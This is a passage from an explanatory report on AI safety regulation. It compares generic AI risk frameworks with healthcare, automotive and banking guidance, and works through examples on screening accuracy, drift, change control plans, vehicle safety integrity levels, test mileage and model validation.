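| Cybersecurity | Usable general controls, with AI-specific threats covered mostly by guidance |
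| Quality management | Some relevant clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, despite its different aims |
| Conformity assessment | A basis in general principles and guidance |

The most serious mismatch is in the risk management row, and a mapper who compared only headings would miss it. ISO/IEC 42001 has a clause called "AI risk assessment" and Article 9 of the Act requires risk management, but the Joint Research Centre found that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A lender could treat a biased model mainly as a threat to its reputation, rather than as a harm to the applicants the model wrongly rejects. The label "intersects" would have alerted European drafters to this difference, and it is probably the right one because ISO/IEC 42001 also has clauses on assessing a system's impact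 on individuals and society.

They seem to have reached much the same conclusion. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the European committee had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the specific European context. The proposal for the risk management standard, which the British standards body BSI posted for comment, was to compare ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 with Article 9 and fill the gaps. Drafters who use a crosswalk this way need it only to identify what they still have to write, not to prove that anyone complies.

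### Mappings with and without legal effect

Drafters can refer to an overlapping standard in two ways. A normative reference makes the other standard part of what a company must follow, while an informative table only points to it. Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* explains that in the draft of EN 18286, the European quality management standard, the drafters deliberately used informative mapping tables instead of normative references to other standards. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can use such a table to find procedures and records worth reusing, but the table does not make the certificate proof of compliance with the Act.

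The annex that links a harmonised standard's clauses to articles of the Act is a crosswalk with much more at stake, because the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers. If someone mistakes partial overlap for full coverage, a provider could wrongly believe it has met a legal duty. The Commission reviews the standard against the law before citing it, but no comparable check applies to a table that a supplier makes for its own customers. No crosswalk can settle whether a sector's existing law protects people as well as the Act does, which is a separate legal test.

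## What healthcare guidance adds

Medical device regulators judge a product over its whole life. The maker states what the device is for, works out how it could harm someone, collects clinical evidence, shows that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks, and monitors the device after it goes on sale. Newer guidance explains how to do this for software that learns from data.

### From intended purpose to monitoring after sale

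Suppose a company wants to sell the eye disease classifier described earlier, with its 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity, for screening. It first writes down the intended purpose, which is the provider's statement of what the system is for. This might be to examine eye photographs from adults with diabetes and decide who should see a specialist.

Generic frameworks also ask for a statement of purpose, but in device law much more depends on it. In the EU, the stated purpose helps determine a device's risk class, and therefore whether a notified body must examine the device. According to the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), the clinical data must also represent the intended use, so a maker that extends the purpose to children needs data on children. Under the NIST framework, a company can widen its description of a system without having to provide new evidence.

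Healthcare guidance also adds hazard analysis under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In the introduction to its draft guidance on machine learning, ISO (2026) contrasts this with its generic AI standards, which define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The AI Act's definition is almost the same as ISO 14971's, so device makers already use a definition closer to the Act's than companies that rely on the generic standards do.

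The maker traces each hazard through a sequence of events to a possible injury. For every 10,000 people screened, the classifier misses two who have the disease. If a quarter of people with the disease who go untreated lose their sight, the risk is one case of blindness per 20,000 people screened. To reduce the risk, the maker should first change the design, for instance by making the software flag weaker signs of disease. Protective measures, such as rejecting blurred photographs, come second. Warnings in the instructions come last, presumably because they work only if someone reads them.

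ISO 14971 requires top management to define a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk, but it sets no limit itself, so Pellworth could have written its one-in-ten limit under ISO 14971 too. In healthcare, though, a regulator or notified body examines the maker's reasoning for most devices that carry more than a low risk, and can refuse the product. Fixed limits, where they exist, tend to be in standards for one kind of device. ISO 15197, for home blood glucose meters, requires at least 95% of readings to fall within 15% of the laboratory value, or within 15 mg/dL when glucose is low. Medicine as a whole has no such limit, which fits the earlier argument for setting limits by application.

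Generic frameworks have no close equivalent of clinical evidence. The AI Act requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider defines beforehand, but as MDCG notes, it doesn't use the term "clinical evaluation". A test on stored photographs can show that the classifier recognises the disease, but not that patients are better off, because they may wait a year for the specialist or never go. Device law requires evidence about the device in its intended population, including clinical benefit where that applies. The strength of that evidence varies a lot. Most AI devices in the United States have reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial.

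The maker must then weigh the benefits against the remaining risks. NIST's framework includes examining potential benefits, and Article 9 of the AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but neither requires clinical proof that the benefits outweigh the risks. For the classifier, the balance depends on what it replaces. If treatment saves the sight of four in five people who would otherwise lose it, finding 98 cases prevents about 20 cases of blindness per 10,000 people, compared with no screening. But if the classifier replaces human examiners who would have found 99 cases, it causes one extra case of blindness per 50,000 people, and the maker needs some other benefit to justify it, such as reaching towns that have no examiner.

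Weighing a device's benefits against its risks can justify a device with a high error rate if patients have no better option. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, point out that regulators treat a device as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks, whereas patients often take "safe" to mean that it will not harm them.

After the device goes on sale, the maker must collect and analyse data on its performance, report serious incidents to the authorities and correct faults. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act also require monitoring, but the voluntary frameworks have no authority that receives the reports and can compare them across makers.

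### Machine learning under ISO 14971

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, the clause-by-clause guide mentioned earlier, which applies ISO 14971 to machine learning without changing its requirements. It adds nothing to some clauses. For example, the final draft states that there is no specific guidance for machine learning under management responsibilities. NSF, a testing and certification organisation, reviewed the published version in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) and singled out a table of hazards as the most useful part. The table's 15 rows link problems such as poor data, overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely to work on new cases) and excessive trust by users to possible harms and safeguards.

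The final draft recommends a risk team that includes people who understand machine learning, software testing, usability, the clinical workflow and what the data mean in practice. A nurse, for example, would know that staff skip a blood test when a patient looks well, whereas a data scientist might treat the missing result as a gap to fill in.

ISO also advises makers to set the acceptance criteria for the model's performance at the start, because test results could otherwise influence them. These criteria are separate from the criteria for acceptable risk. A maker might require that the model have 95% sensitivity and that the device lead to no more than one case of blindness per 10,000 people. The device can miss the second requirement even if the model meets the first, for example if patients who get an all-clear stop going to other eye examinations.

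ISO defines bias more broadly than everyday usage does, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", which need not be harmful. A classifier that raises an alarm on weaker signs in people with diabetes treats them differently, probably to their advantage. The maker has to find the differences that cause harm. Chakraborty and Setty give the example of a system that misses skin cancer more often in people with darker skin because its training data did not represent them, which delays their treatment.

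Here, a generic framework also adds something to the sector's rules. ISO 14971 covers harm to people, property and the environment. If the eye classifier rejected more photographs of one ethnic group, and those patients had to come back for another but nobody's health suffered, the hazard analysis might record little or no risk. The AI Act also covers fundamental rights, including discrimination, so the maker would have to consider the difference anyway.

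Drift is a change in a model's performance as patients, equipment or medical practice come to differ from its training data. According to NSF, makers should now plan how often they check for drift, what triggers retraining and when they return to an earlier version, at least where performance after sale affects safety. But the specification mentions drift thresholds without developing them, which is an important omission.

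Suppose the screening programme buys new cameras, and the classifier's sensitivity falls from 98% to 90% while its specificity stays the same. It then misses ten people with the disease per 10,000 screened, instead of two. Alarms fall only from 296 to 288, and chance alone often changes the count by more than that, so a maker that watches the alarm rate probably won't notice. Re-examining 1,000 of the people it cleared is also a weak check, because it would find about one missed case on average, compared with 0.2 before. A much better check is to use the new cameras to photograph 100 people known to have the disease and see whether the classifier catches about 98 of them or about 90. A plan that only promised to "monitor for drift" would allow any of these checks.

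The specification's autonomy scale has six levels, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning. At the lower levels, a doctor can catch an error but may also trust the device too much, while at the higher levels there may be nobody to catch it. A closed-loop insulin pump, which measures glucose and adjusts the dose by itself, needs safeguards that work without a doctor present.

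The specification also distinguishes between improving the device's concept, retraining its model, and continuous learning. A maker that retrains the eye classifier every year can test each new version before releasing it. If the classifier instead learned from each new patient, the version in use would soon differ from the one the maker tested. The maker would need to limit what the device may learn and have a way to undo what it has learned.

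ISO/TS 24971-2 does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF calls this exclusion self-contradictory because these models meet the specification's definition of machine learning. That seems too harsh, since a document can define a broad class and cover only part of it. NSF's examples of borderline devices are more convincing. A maker could use a large language model to read a referral letter and return only "urgent" or "not urgent". The output would be as easy to score as the eye classifier's, but the device would contain an excluded model.

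The exclusion makes more sense for devices that write free text. NSF observes that the guidance suits models with a limited range of outputs and a definable right answer. Two good summaries of a patient's history can have almost no sentences in common, so the maker can't judge the device just by counting correct summaries. ISO 14971 still applies to these devices, and their makers have to do the hazard analysis without this guidance.

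### Approving updates in advance

A maker that significantly changes a device normally has to go back to the regulator. That discourages updates, even when a retrained model would be better for patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe:

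1. the changes the maker intends to make;
2. how it will develop, validate and introduce them;
3. the effects they could have, including new risks.

The FDA reviews the plan with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can introduce the changes the plan covers without a new submission. For the eye classifier, the plan might allow annual retraining on images from new cameras, provided the new version passes a fixed test on both old and new cameras. The third part might discuss the risk that the model gets worse on the old cameras as it improves on the new ones. Using the classifier to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new submission.

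Reviewers should examine the test method as closely as the pass mark. Suppose the plan requires each new version to catch at least 95 out of 100 known cases. A version that catches 93% of cases on average has a 29% chance of passing by luck. If the maker trains five such versions and tests each on 100 fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 82%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger test. With 1,000 cases and the same 95% pass mark, a version that catches 93% on average would pass less than 1% of the time.

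Generic frameworks call for organisations to manage changes, but under NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, no regulator can agree to a particular change beforehand. The FDA can. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans for such changes appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them and the FDA issued guidance.

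### The FDA's unfinished guidance

The FDA's guidance on change plans for AI devices is final, but its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), covers what makers should submit in an application and how they should manage a device over its life. It includes an example of a model card, a short summary of facts about a model. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising this draft is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

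Guidance on generative AI is at an earlier stage. On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither draft nor final guidance. Drafting guidance is another of the agency's priorities for the fiscal year. MedTech Dive reported in August that the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them without generative AI. In September, it reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

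The paper proposes judging risk on two scales: what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. A program that explains what a blood test measures would be low on both scales, while one that changes a patient's drug dose without asking would be high on both. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each combination of ratings would require, or how the scales relate to the existing risk classes for devices. In that respect, the paper is closer to a generic framework than to the rest of device regulation.

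The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it. A model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the FDA, and device makers could refer to the file with permission instead of each collecting the same facts. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that such a file would not authorise the model for any device use, and that each device maker would still have to demonstrate that its own product is safe and effective.

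The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That could work for errors that doctors notice quickly, such as an absurd dose. It is riskier for missed diagnoses, which may not come to light for years, as the drift example suggests. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

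### Combining device law with the AI Act

In Europe, makers of AI medical devices are subject to both medical device law and the AI Act. In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed MDCG 2025-6, a guide to applying the two together. The guide is not legally binding, and its dates are from before the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

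Under the Act's product rules, an AI device is high-risk only if device law requires a notified body to assess it, as it does for most AI devices. The Act does not move a device into a higher class under device law, so high-risk status under the Act is a poor indicator of a device's class under device law.

The maker goes through the single conformity assessment that device law prescribes, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. For many medium-risk devices, notified bodies review the technical files of only a representative sample of products. MDCG confirmed that sampling also applies to AI devices, so a device could go on sale before any outsider has read the AI Act material in its file.

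The maker can also extend its existing quality system instead of building a second one, and it keeps a single set of technical documentation. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide from a software vendor, warns that integration does not make the two sets of requirements equivalent. The main additions are:

| Existing device process | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks to fundamental rights |
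| Data for clinical evaluation | Rules on the quality of training, validation and test data, and checks for bias |
| Technical documentation | Model design, data governance, logging and planned changes |
| Instructions for use | Accuracy, limitations and human oversight measures |
| Monitoring after sale | Interactions with other AI systems, where relevant |

Similar terms can also refer to different parties. A "user" in device law is the person who operates the device, such as a nurse, whereas a "deployer" in the AI Act is often the hospital. A manufacturer that copied its user training plan into the deployer column of a crosswalk could leave out the hospital's own obligations.

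MDCG also qualifies the Act's requirement that people be able to oversee a high-risk system. It explains that a highly autonomous surgical system should not allow someone to intervene at a critical moment if that would put the patient at risk. For example, stopping a robot halfway through closing an artery could be worse than letting it finish. A designer working from the Act alone might conclude that every machine needs a stop button that always works. A sector regulator can add exceptions like MDCG's because it knows what happens in an operating theatre.

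The EU treats planned changes much as the United States does. If the maker of a device that continues to learn specifies future changes in its documentation, and the first conformity assessment covers them, they do not count as a "substantial modification" under the Act. Al-Faruque (2025), in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products*, reported that they should not count as changes to the certified device under device law either. The Act has its own definition of substantial modification, so the maker has to check each unplanned change against both laws.

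### AI in hospitals outside device approval

MDCG 2025-6 leaves a gap for hospitals that build their own devices. Under certain conditions, an EU hospital can make a tumour detector for its own patients without a notified body. The detector is then not high-risk under the Act's product rules, although a company selling the same software would have to meet the full requirements. MDCG acknowledged the risks and promised further guidance. In the United States, RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

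Hospitals also use a lot of AI that is not a medical device, such as scheduling software, but it can be hard to tell whether a product counts as one. Chakraborty and Setty discuss ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes, and argue that EU law does not currently treat them as devices. They say a scribe can avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules if it only transcribes speech, but not if it affects how doctors interpret or prioritise clinical information. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on scribes is stricter about device status, and treats products that use generative AI to summarise a consultation as likely medical devices under UK rules.

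For AI outside device approval, hospital guidance serves some of the same purposes as device law. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group representing industry and health systems, published such guidance in September 2025. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Much of this resembles NIST's framework with hospital examples. The reporting element adds to it by encouraging hospitals to share AI safety events confidentially so they can learn from each other's failures. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no error limits.

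BS 30440, which BSI published in 2023, is easier to audit. It sets requirements for healthcare AI products from the first idea to monitoring in use. A hospital can ask a supplier for evidence that an outside auditor checked the product against these requirements. This gives the hospital some evidence about the product even when no regulator has reviewed it.

The NHS in England went further with two clinical safety standards that predate the generic AI frameworks and apply to health IT generally. DCB0129 covers makers and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy a system. Under both, a clinical safety officer oversees a hazard log and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The hospital has to write its own safety case because the maker can't know every local hazard. If the eye classifier sends its alarms to an inbox that nobody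 reads at weekends, a patient may wait for treatment even though the software worked correctly.

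## What automotive guidance adds

Car makers also identify hazards first and then choose safeguards. ISO 14971 covers a medical device's hazards both in normal use and when something breaks, but the car industry has a separate standard for each case.

### Standards for faults, limits and AI

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunction, such as a loose camera cable or a programming mistake that releases the brakes. The current edition of its part on hazard analysis dates from December 2018, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body. A third edition is in preparation. ISO released a draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) in October, so UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) was probably right to advise readers not to expect the finished edition before 2027.

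ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm caused by an inadequate function when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a car might hit a pedestrian because low sun washed out the image, even though the camera and software worked as designed. The maker has to search for such conditions, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. This is probably the more important of the two standards for a detector that uses machine learning, because a model typically fails by giving a wrong answer while the computer is working correctly.

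ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to the AI inside a vehicle. It also adapts a generic ISO/IEC report on AI in safety functions to road vehicles, so it overlays generic guidance as well as the sector's own. It leaves hazard analysis to the older standards and adds the later steps, including safety requirements for the model, the data, testing and monitoring on the road.

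Automotive guidance doesn't set a pass mark. ISO explains that AI in cars has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that its risk is acceptable. A single pass mark can't cover a whole sector, just as it couldn't cover both uses of the eye classifier.

ISO/PAS 8800 mainly covers machine learning. ISO says it covers the principles of established, well-understood kinds of machine learning, but not the details of any particular method. Neither its scope nor its clause headings mention large or pre-trained general models. A manufacturer that installs one in a car to interpret road scenes is therefore within the scope, whereas ISO/TS 24971-2 excludes large language models in medical devices. But the document will probably give the manufacturer little help with its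 main difficulty, analysing the safety of training data it has never seen. The document also doesn't cover the development of a model that runs in a data centre instead of the vehicle. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026, so this may change.

### From a hazard to a data requirement

Suppose a company is designing a driverless shuttle for town streets, with a top speed of 50 km/h. One hazard is that it fails to brake for a pedestrian. Under ISO 26262, the company rates the hazard on three scales:

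- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. It runs from E0 to E4, which means more than about 10% of operating time.
- **Controllability** is whether the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm. At C1, at least 99% of people could, and at C3, fewer than 90% could.

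The three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The official table works like a sum: if no rating is zero, a total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The same pedestrian detector can get different levels in different vehicles:

| | Driverless town shuttle | Emergency braking in a car with a driver | Driverless lorry on a motorway |
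|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 | E2 (pedestrians are rare) |
| Controllability | C3 | C1 (if 99% of drivers would brake anyway) | C3 |
| Level | D | B | B |

A supplier that develops the detector without knowing the vehicle has to assume a level and hope that the buyer's vehicle matches it.

The rating deliberately leaves out how likely the detector is to fail, because the level determines how much work the company must do to make failure unlikely. Controllability is the scale that generic frameworks most clearly lack. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but ISO 26262 requires an estimate of how many people would manage to intervene in time.

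At level D, the company needs strong protection against faults, such as a second computer that can stop the shuttle if the main one fails. This protection does not help when a detector with no fault still misses a pedestrian, so the company also has to work out what the detector must achieve.

At 50 km/h, the shuttle covers about 14 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 21 metres to stop. If the camera can first see a pedestrian at 40 metres, the detector must recognise the person within the remaining 19 metres, or 1.4 seconds. At ten images per second, the camera captures 13 images in that time.

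The model's misses across the 13 images of a pedestrian are not independent, because a coat that causes a miss in one image will probably cause one in the next. If they were independent, a model that misses a person in 10% of images would miss the same person in all 13 about once in ten trillion pedestrians. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 wears something that the model never recognises, it will miss one in 10,000 however many images it gets. The requirement should therefore limit how many people the model misses rather than how many images it misses them in.

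Suppose the company allows the model to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 under each set of conditions. That would be far too many for the whole shuttle, so another sensor, such as radar, would have to catch nearly all the pedestrians the model misses. To show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit, the company must test it on about 3,000 different pedestrians under each set of conditions, with no misses, by a rule explained below. Three kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather and five groups of people, including children and wheelchair users, make 60 combinations, so the test needs about 180,000 pedestrians. None of them can come from the training data, and someone has to check the labels.

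Some combinations, such as wheelchair users in snow at night, will be too rare to film in such numbers. The company can stage them, simulate them or change the design. Lowering the top speed to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance to about 9 metres and gives the detector 3.7 seconds instead of 1.4. The company can also decide not to run the shuttle in snow.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft UN rules, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the maker must describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The shuttle's domain might be twelve named streets in daylight, with no snow and no more than 5 mm of rain per hour.

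The domain limits what the company has to prove. If the shuttle never drives in snow, the company needs no evidence about snow. But the shuttle must detect when it is about to leave its domain and respond safely. If snow starts to fall halfway along a street, the shuttle has to detect it and stop somewhere out of the way.

Generic frameworks don't require the system itself to detect that conditions have changed and stop. A statement of intended purpose and the AI Act's instructions for use are documents for people to read. If Pellworth's forklift camera had had a defined domain that excluded fogged lenses, and a means of detecting them, the truck would not have moved in the cold store.

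A generic framework could require every system to detect when it reaches its limits, but it could not list the conditions that set those limits. Rainfall matters for a shuttle but not for software that screens CVs. The equivalent condition for the CV software might be an applicant whose career is unlike any in the training data, which is much harder to measure than rainfall.

A narrow domain makes the safety claim easier to support, but the vehicle reaches the edge of that domain more often, and each time it has to stop or hand over control.

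### Why nobody can drive enough test miles

The most direct way to show that a vehicle is safe enough is to drive it and count the crashes. US roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven, so a natural acceptance criterion is fewer than one.

If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/*n*. Lowering it to 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles of driving without one. One fatal crash raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million.

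Safe vehicles will often fail this test too. A vehicle twice as safe as the criterion requires has only a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without a fatal crash, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

A company with 100 test cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 60 years to drive 300 million miles. Strictly, it would also have to start again after every software update that could affect safety, unless it could show that the old evidence still applied. The miles count only for the operational design domain in which they were driven, so test miles from dry American suburbs provide little evidence of how safely the cars would drive in Glasgow in November.

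The calculation differs for vehicles already in service. The International Energy Agency counted about 8,000 robotaxis in private fleets in the United States and China in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). If each drove 50,000 miles a year, together they would cover 300 million miles in nine months. But those miles would be split among several companies with different software, and a regulator has to decide before the vehicles go into service.

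### What fills the gap

Part of the answer is to count events that are more common than deaths. *Automated vehicles* (2026), from the British Department for Transport, cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million miles. This is good evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, because even if there were no fatal crashes in those miles, the upper bound would be 5.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Estimating deaths from injuries requires assuming that the ratio between them is about the same as for human drivers, but a machine that avoids minor collisions could still make rare, deadly mistakes.

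A company can use simulation to test its shuttle in large numbers of rare situations, such as a million versions of a child stepping out from behind a van. This helps only if the simulated child and camera resemble real ones closely enough, so the company also needs track and road tests to check the simulator. After launch, ideally with a small fleet at first, monitoring can catch problems the tests missed.

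None of these is sufficient alone, so makers combine them in a safety case, like those the NHS requires for health software. Two documents explain how to do this for automated driving. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition dates from 2023, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists in detail what a safety case must consider, from sensor faults to maintenance, but doesn't prescribe particular tests or set an acceptable level of risk. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, is closer to a design guide. It covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, and an annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

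The shuttle's safety case might start with the claim that the shuttle is no more dangerous to pedestrians than a careful human driver on the same streets. Narrower claims would support this one, namely that the shuttle recognises pedestrians in time, brakes when it recognises them, and stops when it leaves its domain. Each claim needs evidence and a list of assumptions, for instance that the pedestrians in the test data resemble those in the town.

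### The UN regulation

In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules apply to systems that do all of the driving within their domain, including those that require a driver to take over on request. The rules do not cover ordinary driver assistance.

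The same technical rules come in two legal forms. One is a regulation, not yet in force, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object to what will be Regulation No. 185. Only objections from more than a fifth of them would stop it, which is unlikely because the members who voted in June were unanimous. It should therefore take effect at the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it would do so about a month after the vote.

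The other form is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which each country decides whether to adopt into its own law. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that the United States and China both voted for it. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not make the text binding, though it could still influence American regulators. The EU regulates AI in vehicles mainly through vehicle law, since the AI Act applies to vehicles only indirectly.

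A maker must have an audited safety management system, show that its test methods are credible, submit a safety case, record driving data and report on the vehicle's performance in service. The vehicle must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. One line states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which is a good aim, but no finite test can establish that a system meets it.

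Without a number, approval depends heavily on which authority reads the safety case. Under the 1958 agreement, a lenient decision in one country could put a vehicle on the roads of many others. UNECE has drafted guidance to make authorities more consistent, but its *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date. The first applications could therefore arrive before the guidance is adopted.

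### Britain's safety principles

Great Britain is building its own system on top of the UN rules. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs technical approval and then a separate authorisation, which tests whether it can drive safely and legally without a human. The law firm CMS expects the Act to be fully in operation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

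Authorisation will depend partly on a statement of safety principles. The government consulted on a draft of ten principles until September 2026. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final version would come before it in 2027. The draft requires vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If careful drivers had half the average rate of fatal crashes, the 300 million miles would become 600 million.

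The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of its principles. *Automated vehicles* explains that British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, and that crash figures become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The principles instead describe behaviour, such as responding to hazards early and adjusting to the weather.

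The department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers, but this is less certain than it sounds. A driving test works for humans partly because someone who can handle a roundabout can also be trusted to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat. Examiners can't assume that of a machine, so they need to test it on much more than they would a human.

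Monitoring will have to catch the faults that examiners miss. The Act already requires the government to report each year on how safely the vehicles drive. Salisbury (2026) reported in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that a transport minister confirmed ongoing monitoring in a parliamentary debate on 25 November. The Institute of the Motor Industry objects that the draft principles don't require competence from the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. The objection is reasonable, because a garage that refits a camera at a slightly wrong angle could invalidate much of the maker's evidence.

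### Can a safety case turn out to be wrong?

Critics argue that a safety case is hard to falsify because the people who write it choose the claims and the evidence, and people who set out to argue that a vehicle is safe will usually find support. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism of safety cases in general in 2011 and recommended trying to show that a system is unsafe instead. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

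Engineers may also lack the methods to build an assurance case. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) quotes a software architect who works on driver assistance and aims for no more than one failure per 100 million hours, but says "we don't have the tools or methodologies to have assurance cases". This opinion comes from only one of 18 interviews, though the architect is involved in the work on ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 uses the same figure for random hardware failures at level D, where engineers can calculate it from the known failure rates of parts. No such calculation exists for a neural network's mistakes, and confirming the figure by driving would take one car about 34,000 years without a failure.

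Defenders reply that a safety case can include ways to show that its own claims are false. Under UL 4600, makers attach measurable indicators to their claims and track them on the road. The shuttle company might claim that its shuttle recognises a pedestrian late at most once per 10,000 miles. If this happens five times in the first 10,000 miles, the claim is very probably false, because the chance of five or more would be about 0.4% if it were true. The company can learn this before anyone is hurt, and without driving 300 million miles. However, the log of late recognitions will not include pedestrians the shuttle never recognised, so someone also has to review recordings or compare them with data from another sensor.

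Another reply is that fixed tests are not clearly better, because a maker can tune a vehicle to pass a test it knows in advance. Even Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases".

The defenders have the better argument if the company sets its limits before it collects the data. Otherwise, the company can see five late recognitions and then decide that five is acceptable. The UN rules require monitoring and reporting but set no such limits, so the approval authority should insist on them before it accepts a safety case.

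## What financial guidance adds

A lender can learn from its model's failures much more easily than a car maker can, because the failures are common and the lender records them. Of 5,000 people who borrow from a bank, a hundred or more may default, and within a few years the bank can compare who defaulted with what its model predicted. US bank supervisors have expected banks to make such comparisons since 2011.

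### Model risk management

The 2011 guidance is usually called SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that contained it. The Federal Reserve wrote the guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The core of the method is still validation, which means checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are.

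Validation includes checking conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design makes sense. Suppose a bank trained a model to predict loan defaults using data from ten years of low interest rates. The model might do well in every test on that data and still have learned nothing about borrowers whose payments double. For models too complex to check against a theory, SR 26-2 suggests using interpretability measures or comparing them with other models.

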